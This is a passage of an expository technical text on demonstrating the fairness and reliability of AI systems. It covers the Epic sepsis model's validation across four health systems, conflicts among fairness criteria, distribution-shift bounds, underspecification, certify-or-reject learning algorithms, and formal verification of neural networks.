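# Demonstrating that AI systems are fair and reliable: verification methods and their limits across deployment situations

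## What it takes to show that a system is fair or reliable

Showing that an AI system is fair or reliable means giving evidence that it treats groups of people fairly and works dependably. People other than its developer must be able to check that evidence. Buyers need it to choose a system, regulators need it to decide whether to allow the system's use, and people affected by the system need it to contest its decisions. The systems range from classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as "likely to repay" and "unlikely to repay", to language models and agents (language models that carry out tasks by operating other software). Nearly all the evidence comes from cases the tester had available (the test population), but the system is then used on other cases (the deployment population).

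### One sepsis alarm in four health systems

Epic Systems, a US vendor of hospital record software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Every 15 minutes the model scores each adult patient from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a set level. Epic tested version 2 at three sites and reported an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86. AUROC, also called AUC or the c-statistic, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2.

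*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) measured the model's performance in 227,091 encounters at four health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Encounters with Black patients | 15% | 5% | 66% | 43% |
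| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of non-sepsis encounters flagged at that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The model's AUROC was in line with Epic's figure, and at two sites it was higher. The score thresholds a hospital would act on varied far more. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share, so Emory's threshold would have missed more cases at Michigan. Each site had also fine-tuned the model's parameters on its own past patients before switching it on. Wong and colleagues therefore measured four related models, and could not say how the model would perform without fine-tuning.

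Epic's test is still decent evidence that the method can rank patients by risk. But a fifth hospital can't use the test to choose the score that triggers an alert, or to predict how many false alarms its nurses will answer.

### The parts of a claim

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of treating such questions as questions about claims. The report grew out of a 2019 workshop, held when AI companies were publishing non-binding ethics principles that outsiders could not check. It proposed that developers instead make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to be falsifiable and on which evidence and arguments can bear. The report lists promises that developers typically make, some of which are much easier to check than others. An outsider with access could find out whether a company follows its own data usage protocols,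 but it would be much harder to check whether the company acts in line with "society's interests".

Brundage and colleagues use "verifiable" loosely. They mostly mean claims that evidence can make more or less likely without settling them, whereas formal verification mathematically proves that a model meets a written property for every input in a stated region. They concede that some important claims cannot be verified at all. From safety engineering, they borrow the practice of separating a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two.

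A checkable claim about fairness or reliability has five parts: a named system and version, a measure, a threshold on that measure, a population, and a degree of confidence. For example, the sepsis study supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that version 2 of Epic's model, as fine-tuned at MetroHealth, reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 for sepsis under the Sepsis-3 criteria among the adult encounters the study included there between October 2023 and October 2024. The 95% interval ran from 0.92 to 0.93.

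If the version isn't stated, "Epic's sepsis model" could mean the 2018 product, which more than 100 organizations still used in August 2025. That product's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four health systems.

The measure causes more trouble, because two people can use the same word for different quantities. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one locally trained copy of version 2 on a single set of 198,494 encounters. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. The method of scoring matters as much as the definition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score before onset, and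 0.62 judging every score separately.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis prediction model, while researchers at Michigan found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The figures differed because the two sides measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, so a prediction could count as correct even if a doctor had already noticed the sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

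A claim can become false advertising if it omits or overstates the population it covers. Workado sold a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, a claim that covered "all types of text", according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, and that it was 53% accurate in independent tests on general-purpose content. The FTC's final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making such claims unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them.

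The face-recognition company IntelliVision advertised software with "zero gender or racial bias", and the FTC alleged that it had no evidence for this. Better testing could not have proved the claim, because "bias" doesn't specify a measure and no finite sample can establish that the gap between groups is exactly zero. A test can only support the claim that the gap is smaller than some stated size.

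The number of cases limits how small a gap a test can rule out, so the claim has to state its confidence. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.88 for White patients, with a 95% interval from 0.88 to 0.89, based on 4,520 sepsis cases. For patients they classed as multiracial or other, the estimate was 0.90, but with only 36 cases the interval ran from 0.85 to 0.94, so the model might perform somewhat worse for these patients or a good deal better. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome category. Small minorities, who are often the people a fairness claim is about, will often fall short of that.

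### Fairness in counts

Most definitions of fairness compare rates between groups. Suppose an alarm screens 1,000 patients in each of two groups, with these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, alarm | 120 | 60 |
| Sepsis, no alarm | 80 | 40 |
| No sepsis, alarm | 80 | 90 |
| No sepsis, no alarm | 720 | 810 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true. Here it is 200 of 1,000 people in group A (20%) and 100 of 1,000 in group B (10%). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true cases that the system marks positive, here 120 of 200 in group A and 60 of 100 in group B, or 60% in both. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of untrue cases that it marks positive, here 80 of 800 and 90 of 900, or 10% in both. The acceptance rate is the share of the whole group that it marks positive, correctly or not, which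 is 20% in group A and 15% in group B. The term suits lending and hiring better than medicine. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive marks that are correct, which is 120 of 200 in group A (60%) and 60 of 150 in group B (40%).

The alarm meets one of three fairness criteria. It fails demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates. It passes equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. It fails predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive value. A vendor and a critic could therefore use the same eight numbers to reach opposite conclusions about whether the system is fair. This is an example of a general conflict between the criteria. Equalized odds is appealing for a sepsis alarm because a sick patient in either group has the same chance of setting it off. Demographic parity would be a strange aim if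 one group is older and falls ill more often. The case for demographic parity is stronger in lending, where past discrimination may have shaped the records of who repaid.

Wong and colleagues included a fairness audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity in their study of the sepsis model. They found that performance followed each group's sepsis rate, with no major departures. But the audit compared groups by prevalence, typical scores and AUROC, not by error rates at the alert score. The finding is somewhat reassuring, but it does not establish equalized odds, because two groups can have the same AUROC and quite different true positive rates at a common alert score.

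Individual fairness requires that people who differ only slightly, or only in a protected attribute such as race, get the same decision. Group totals cannot confirm this, because unfair decisions in opposite directions can cancel out. A matched-pair test checks it more directly by changing one attribute of an input, such as a name, and comparing the two outputs.

### Reliability beyond average accuracy

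Two agents can have the same accuracy but differ in reliability. Suppose each completes 60% of the same 100 tasks on average over repeated runs. One always succeeds on the same 60 tasks and fails on the other 40, while the other has a 60% chance of success on every task each time. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but can't fully rely on the second for any of them.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. With five independent attempts at each task, the erratic agent has a pass@5 of about 99% and a pass^5 of about 8%, while the steady agent has 60% on both.

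In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car engineering, and treat this kind of repeatability as one component of reliability. They also want performance to stay stable under small changes, such as a reworded request or a tool that times out, and they want a system to signal when it is likely to fail. A system does this well if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Their final component is the severity of failures, which they leave out of their overall score because averaging would hide a rare catastrophe.

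*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) applies the same dimensions to ordinary classifiers and prognostic models, where they are as easy to overlook. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 from the sepsis model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A nurse who reads it that way will misjudge the risk in a consistent direction, even if the model's AUROC is high.

### How conditions change

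Distribution shift is any difference between the test and deployment populations in the mix of cases or in how the features a system uses (X) relate to outcomes (Y). It helps to distinguish types of shift because they weaken different parts of a claim, though in practice they tend to occur together.

A model's measured performance can fall when the distribution of its inputs, P(X), changes, even if the chance of the outcome given those inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models whose median AUROC was 0.76 on the data used to build them and 0.64 on new patients. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the second figure to 0.68. About a third of the drop therefore came from the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

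Prevalence can change while sick patients go on looking the way sick patients looked before, and healthy ones likewise. *Validation of prediction models* describes something close to this among patients hospitalized with heart failure: the baseline risk differed substantially between centers and periods, while the effects of the predictors hardly varied. A pure change in prevalence leaves the true and false positive rates alone, because each concerns only the true cases or only the untrue ones. PPV mixes the two. With prevalence p,

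PPV = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

Oregon's sepsis alarm had a true positive rate of 60%, a false positive rate of 12% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 26%. With the same true and false positive rates, the PPV would drop to about 8% at MetroHealth's sepsis prevalence of 1.8%. MetroHealth's actual PPV was 20% because its false positive rate was only 4%, so the two sites differed in more than prevalence.

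A model's overall performance may differ between hospitals because the mix of patients differs. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model detects sepsis more easily in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it in the hospital. At Michigan, 39% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory. The model's average performance can therefore differ between the two hospitals even if it performs equally well within each group at both.

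The mix of patients also affects how easily an overall rate reveals unfairness. Black patients made up 2% of sepsis cases at the Oregon hospital and 57% at Emory. Suppose a model's true positive rate were 20 points lower for Black patients than for everyone else. This gap would lower the overall rate by less than half a point in Oregon, which would be easy to miss, and by more than 11 points at Emory.

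The most damaging change is in P(Y|X), the relation between features and outcomes. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off version 1 of the sepsis model. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that COVID-19 had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was raising false alerts. Tests run before the pandemic could not have shown that the model would be reliable under those conditions.

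Such a change is hard to recognize from the outside. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% around the time of the first COVID-19 cases. They did not measure accuracy, and they note that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker group of patients. Even a perfectly accurate alert would have gone off for a larger share of that group.

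A system can also bring about the change itself. If an alarm leads doctors to treat patients early and some never develop sepsis, its correct warnings start to look like false ones. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that a single validation study covers only one place and period, and that no model is ever validated permanently. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that audits of the most capable AI systems should state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings should lapse when a key assumption fails.

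The evidence for a claim can be a theorem about fairness measures, a formal verification of one fixed model, or a statistical certificate, which uses a sample to bound an error rate or fairness gap with stated confidence. It can also come from experiments, comparisons of one model across places and years, records of systems in use, or outside audits. These kinds of evidence differ greatly in rigor and in the resources they require, and the most rigorous do not always generalize best to new conditions. Evaluators need to ask which changes each conclusion would survive: new inputs, a different prevalence, another mix of groups, an altered relation between features and outcomes, or the next version of the system.

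## Theory: which findings survive a change of population

A theorem holds in every population that meets its conditions, including populations nobody has tested, so some findings about fairness carry over exactly to new places and years. But an evaluator often can't check those conditions without knowing outcomes in the new population.

### Why fairness measures conflict

The invented sepsis alarm that screened two groups of 1,000 patients passed equalized odds and failed predictive parity. Given how the two groups differed in prevalence, this was close to inevitable. In a group of N people with prevalence p, a system produces TPR × p × N true positives and FPR × (1 − p) × N false positives. The ratio of false to true positives is therefore FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p). By the definition of PPV, the same ratio equals (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives

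FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different prevalence, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ. The only exception is a system with no false positives, which has a PPV of 100% and an FPR of zero in both groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were true, and the groups had different reoffending rates. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two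 years, so p/(1 − p) was 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal PPV and equal TPR, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher still because the tool also rated a larger share of Black reoffenders high-risk.

The choice of measure can affect how long people spend in prison. If a high-risk rating adds ten months to a sentence and the false positive rate is 20 points higher in one group, members of that group who would not have reoffended serve two months more on average than their counterparts, even if the rating is equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, so a court can't use the identity to decide which measure to prefer. The identity also doesn't explain why prevalence differs. If police detect offenses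 more often in one group, part of the difference comes from how offenses are recorded.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about three conditions for systems that output a probability instead of a yes or no. Calibration within groups requires scores to match the actual rate of true cases in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3 are true cases. Balance for the positive class requires true cases to have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who are not true cases.

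Simple algebra shows why calibration and balance conflict. Let x be the average score of true cases in a group and y the average score of untrue cases. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its prevalence p, so p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). Balance makes x and y the same in both groups, so p must be the same too. The argument fails only if x is 1 and y is 0, when the division is undefined and the system predicts every outcome perfectly.

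All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal prevalence or the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all three only if the groups have nearly equal prevalence or its predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgment. So if prevalence differs between groups and a risk score makes mistakes, an evaluator doesn't need to run a test to reject a claim that the score is fair on all these measures.

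### When only prevalence changes

The conflict between measures exists within a single population. A separate problem arises when a system passes a chosen measure in one population and is then used in another. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) analyzed one such change, where prevalence may rise or fall by different amounts in different groups, but the distribution of features among true cases and among untrue cases stays the same within each group.

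Under this assumption, equalized odds carries over exactly, because a change in prevalence alone does not affect each group's true and false positive rates. Any gap in error rates between groups therefore stays the same size.

The acceptance rate mixes true and untrue cases in proportion to prevalence:

acceptance rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR).

For a system that does better than chance, the acceptance rate rises linearly with prevalence, and PPV rises along a curve. Suppose two groups start out identical, and then prevalence in group B rises from 30% to 50%.

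| | Group A, throughout | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Acceptance rate | 31% | 31% | 45% |
| PPV | 77% | 77% | 89% |

The system met all three criteria before the change. Afterwards it still met equalized odds, but it failed demographic parity by 14 points and failed predictive parity. Nobody altered the model, and its error rates on positive and negative cases were exactly the same as before.

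Could a better model have kept demographic parity? Asiaee and Aryan prove that this is impossible except in special cases. Demographic parity before and after the change requires the acceptance rates of both groups to move by the same amount. By the formula above, this means

(change in p for A) × (TPR − FPR for A) = (change in p for B) × (TPR − FPR for B).

One exception is a useless classifier, whose TPR equals its FPR, so that prevalence has no effect on the share of people it accepts. The other is when the changes in prevalence happen to shift both groups' acceptance rates equally. In the example, TPR − FPR is 0.7 in both groups, so group A's prevalence would also have had to rise by 20 points. If TPR − FPR were only 0.35 in group A, its prevalence would have had to rise by 40 points.

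With a fixed model, predictive parity survives a change of population only if the odds p/(1 − p) change by the same factor in both groups, because PPV depends on those odds multiplied by TPR/FPR. Asiaee and Aryan list equal TPR/FPR ratios across groups as a further exception, but equal ratios alone don't preserve predictive parity. Both groups in the example have a ratio of 8, and their PPVs still diverge.

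Asiaee and Aryan's experiments match the algebra. On synthetic data, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03 however much they changed prevalence, while the demographic parity gap grew from near zero to more than 0.2. But they built these data to satisfy the assumption, so the experiments can't show how often real populations change in this way.

They also tested a repair that estimates the new prevalences from unlabeled data (cases whose outcomes are unknown) and resets each group's threshold. On synthetic data, it cut the demographic parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by about two points, but it raised the equalized odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15. A developer who must restore demographic parity after such a shift may therefore have to give up equalized odds, which had survived the shift.

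### A bound on error in a new population

These results are exact because they assume a great deal about the shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, assume almost nothing about it and get a ceiling on the error rate instead of an exact value. They consider a class of candidate classifiers, such as all linear rules on a given set of features, and prove that with high probability every classifier in the class satisfies

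new error ≤ old error + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ.

The old error is the classifier's error rate in the original population, which the developer can estimate from labeled test cases.

The divergence measures how much difference classifiers in this class can detect between the two populations. Any two classifiers in the class may disagree more often in one population than in the other, and the divergence is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rates across all pairs. It can be estimated from unlabeled cases, because checking whether two classifiers disagree doesn't require knowing the right answer. In practice, researchers approximate a divergence of this kind by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and they take more errors to mean that the populations are more alike.

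The sampling term allows for having only m unlabeled cases from each population. It equals

4 × √((2d·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m),

where δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. Linear rules on nine features have a VC dimension of 10. For these, with 100,000 unlabeled cases from each population and 95% confidence, the sampling term comes to 20 percentage points. With ten million cases it still exceeds 2 points. Modern neural networks are far more flexible than this, so for them the bound is usually too loose to say anything.

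The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the old and new populations that any single classifier in the class achieves. The proof compares a given classifier with h\*, the one that achieves this minimum. The given classifier's error on new cases is at most the new error of h\* plus the rate at which the two disagree on new cases. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on old cases plus half the divergence, and their disagreement rate on old cases is at most the sum of their old errors. The given classifier's new error is therefore at most its old error, plus half the divergence, plus the old and new errors of h\*, which sum to λ.

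Nobody can estimate λ without labels from the new population, because λ includes the error rate on that population. If a hospital's new patients had exactly the same features as before but every outcome were reversed, a classifier that had been perfect would always be wrong. The divergence would be zero, and no amount of unlabeled data would reveal the problem. The bound would still hold, because any classifier that is right about a case in one population would be wrong about it in the other, which makes λ equal to 1.

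Real changes are rarely so extreme, but milder ones have the same structure. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that a meaningful bound needs one term for the difference in features and another for the difference in how features relate to outcomes.

Later work has tightened the bound without removing λ. Suppose there is no shift and the best classifier in the class is wrong 10% of the time. Then λ is 20%, and even with unlimited data Ben-David and colleagues' bound allows an error of 30%. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed how to drop the old-error term by training the classifier to disagree with each candidate rule no more often than that rule is wrong. This lowers the bound in the example to 20%, plus a small allowance for imperfect training. But Stavropoulos notes that there is still no general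 way to estimate λ without test labels.

The bound covers overall error, so it can support a fairness claim only if an evaluator applies it to each group separately. Each group has fewer cases, which makes the sampling term larger. Other researchers have directly derived worst-case bounds on fairness gaps for shifts of limited size.

### Models with equal test scores

Ben-David and colleagues' bound gives the same upper limit on error in the new population to every classifier in a class that has the same error in the old one, but those classifiers may perform quite differently in the new population. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out test data. The procedure then picks one of them more or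 less arbitrarily.

The simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns: how fast the disease spreads (β) and how long people stay infectious (D). Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine this difference but not β or D separately. Pairs of values that fit the early weeks equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in larger models by retraining them many times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets a model's starting point. Fifty copies of an image classifier all scored close to 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A larger model trained on far more data was more accurate on the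 distorted images, but its copies still varied much more on them than on the standard test.

Models that perform almost equally well on a standard test can still differ in fairness. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. Every copy's judgments correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The team also measured how strongly each copy associated occupations with women or men, and the correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some copies relied on gender stereotypes far more than others, and scores on the similarity test gave little indication of which ones.

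The medical results are less clear-cut. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied in accuracy within particular skin types. For one skin type, with 798 images, the variation was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but for another it was consistent with sampling noise. The effect was stronger in genetics. The team built 1,000 versions of a genetic score for eye pressure that did about equally well on British participants in a health database. Each version's performance on British participants was only weakly related to its performance on non-British participants (rank correlation 0.135).

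Underspecification doesn't affect error rates if only prevalence changes, because any fixed model then keeps the rates it had in each group. It matters when the features of true or untrue cases change, as they do with a new camera. A developer who retrains a model on the same data and gets the same test score still can't assume that the retrained model will perform on new populations as the old one did. D'Amour and colleagues propose testing directly for the required behavior, for instance by measuring accuracy by skin type or on images from a different camera.

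### Algorithms that certify or decline

A bound on new error is little use if nobody can compute it. All known methods for computing the divergence exactly take time that grows exponentially with the number of features, even for linear classifiers. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid the computation by letting the algorithm refuse. It receives labeled cases from the old population and unlabeled cases from the new one. It then either rejects the new population or accepts it and outputs a classifier. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

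- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, the classifier's error in the new population is at most a chosen level ε.
- Completeness: if the features have the same distribution in both populations, the algorithm accepts.

Without completeness the task would be trivial, because an algorithm that always refused would never be wrong.

One of their methods compares moments, which are the averages of single features and of products of features. If the moments in the new data differ too much from those in the old population, the algorithm rejects the new data. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the old labeled data and classifies each case by the polynomial's sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that were close in the old population are also close in the new one.

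The proof also requires the true rule to lie between two polynomials everywhere, and the average gap between them to be small in the old population. Researchers have shown that this holds, or obtained a guarantee another way, for a limited set of models. In the table, d is the number of features.

| Model class | Assumption about the old population's features | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers through the origin | Standardized and log-concave, a family that includes the bell curve | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
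| All linear classifiers, if one is exactly right in both populations | Independent bell curves | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Intersections of a fixed number of linear classifiers | Independent bell curves or independent fair coin flips | Polynomial in d for a fixed ε |
| Decision trees with s nodes | Independent fair coin flips | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Neural networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units | Bounded, with a further limit on extreme values | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |

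*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks that predict a number. It also covers deeper networks of any fixed depth, but the running time can then grow exponentially with the number of units in the first layer and with the precision required, which makes the algorithms too slow for networks of the size now in use.

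The assumptions about the old population are a serious limitation, because age, blood pressure and diagnosis codes in a hospital's records are not independent coin flips. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that some such assumption is probably unavoidable, since without one the task is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even for linear classifiers. It also proves that, without such assumptions, any efficient algorithm that can decline a whole population can be turned into one that declines individual cases. This would suit a hospital better, since the hospital could refer unfamiliar patients to a doctor and let the system score the rest. For linear classifiers, the difficulty disappears if the algorithm can first obtain the correct labels for cases it chooses.

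Completeness is also a weak requirement, since it guarantees acceptance only for populations with identical features. The original algorithms could reject after even a tiny shift, according to *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), which supplies versions that accept mild shifts. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) also gives algorithms that accept a wider range of harmless shifts.

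None of these algorithms can certify accuracy unconditionally. The simplest guarantee assumes that a single rule gives the correct label in both populations. When no such rule exists, the guaranteed error becomes a multiple of λ, plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues proved that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. In the hospital with reversed outcomes, every moment would match and the algorithm would accept, but its classifier would be wrong about nearly everyone. This is consistent with the theorem because λ would be 1 in that case.

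### What unlabeled data can refute

If an evaluator in the worked example sees group B's acceptance rate rise from 31% to 45% but doesn't yet know any outcomes, there are at least three possible explanations.

| What changed in group B | Prevalence | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only prevalence | 50% | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Only the share of people who get flagged; outcome rates among flagged and unflagged people are as before | 40% | 88% | 17% | 77% |
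| Untrue cases now resemble true ones more often | 30% | 80% | 30% | 53% |

Group A still has a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 10% and a PPV of 77%. Under the first explanation, the system satisfies equalized odds but fails predictive parity. Under the second, it satisfies predictive parity but fails equalized odds, and under the third it fails both. The evaluator sees the same acceptance rate in all three cases. The jump in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic was ambiguous in the same way.

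Unlabeled data can still refute the first explanation in some cases. If only prevalence changed, the acceptance rate must lie between the FPR and the TPR, here between 10% and 80%. A rate of 85% would rule it out. Scores allow a stricter check, because each threshold gives its own estimate of the new prevalence:

p = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

At the original threshold this gives (0.45 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 50%. Suppose a stricter threshold had a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 2% in the old population, and now flags 35% of group B. The same calculation then gives (0.35 − 0.02) / 0.48, or 69%. If only prevalence had changed, the two estimates would agree apart from sampling error, so with enough cases the disagreement shows that something else has changed. Agreement would be weaker evidence that only prevalence had changed, because the relation between features and outcomes could have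 changed while leaving the distribution of scores consistent with a change in prevalence alone.

The second explanation is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of features changes but the chance of the outcome given those features does not. Unlabeled data can't refute this assumption, because the assumption allows the new population to have any distribution of features. The data can only show that some new cases are unlike any in the old data, so past outcomes offer little guidance about them.

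The evaluator can find out which explanation is correct by collecting a modest number of outcomes, but not from unlabeled data alone, however much there is. If the evaluator followed up 200 randomly chosen flagged people in group B, the 95% interval for PPV would be roughly 84% to 93% under the first explanation, 72% to 83% under the second and 46% to 60% under the third. Some evaluators can observe outcomes for only some people. A lender learns whether accepted applicants repay, which is enough to measure PPV, but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so it can't measure the true and false positive rates directly.

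## Mathematical proofs about a fixed model

Tracking outcomes shows how a system performs in one new population, and an evaluator has to repeat the work for the next. Formal verification needs no population data because it concerns only the model. A program called a verifier treats the trained network as a fixed mathematical function and searches for a proof that it has a given property. If it finds one, the proof also covers inputs that nobody has recorded.

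### How a property is written

A property has the form "for every input x that meets condition P, the output f(x) meets condition Q". VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification programs, includes many kinds of property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-standing test case called ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and scores five possible pieces of advice. Here P gives a range for each of the five numbers, and Q restricts the advice.

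For an image classifier, P usually covers every image close to one test image, such as those whose color values differ from the original by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255. Q then requires the same label for all of them. P can also describe two inputs at once. For example, a network that estimates how many database records match a query should give a larger estimate for the larger of two inputs.

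The verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets P but whose output violates Q. It proves that none exists, finds one, or runs out of time before doing either.

### How a verifier decides

Most of the networks in these tests use ReLU units. A ReLU unit returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a network with one input and two such units,

y = relu(x) + relu(−x),

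where x lies between −1 and 1. The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. It is true, because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1.

The simplest method calculates a range of possible values for each layer in turn. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum, y, is at most 2. This bound isn't enough. It is loose because the method ignores that both units depend on the same x, which would have to be 1 and −1 at once for y to reach 2.

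Splitting the range at zero solves the problem. When x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so y ≤ 1. When x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so again y ≤ 1. Both halves satisfy y ≤ 1.5, so the bound holds over the whole range.

This method is called branch and bound, and it works the same way on larger networks:

1. Bound the output over the region. If the bound satisfies Q, the region is finished.
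2. If not, search the region for a counterexample. If the search finds one, the property is false and the verifier stops.
3. If not, split the region in two, or consider separately the cases where some ReLU unit is active and inactive, and return to step 1 for each part.

The proof is complete when no parts remain. But a network with 300 ReLU units, such as those in ACAS Xu, has up to 2^300 combinations of active and inactive units, or about 10^90. Modern verifiers therefore put a lot of work into getting better bounds in step 1, so that they need fewer splits. Instead of a plain range, they keep a linear formula for each unit. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

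relu(z) ≤ u/(u − l) × (z − l).

In the example, this gives relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without splitting.

Linear bounds are not always exact. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs, where x₁ runs from 0 to 8 and x₂ from −1 to 1:

y = 1 − 0.1 × relu(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1 × relu(x₁ − 6x₂).

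Plain ranges give y ≥ −1.8, and the linear formula improves this to y ≥ −0.96. The true minimum is −0.6, which a verifier finds by checking separately the cases where each unit is active or inactive. If both units are active, y = 1 − 0.2x₁, which is at least −0.6. If either is inactive, y is at least −0.4.

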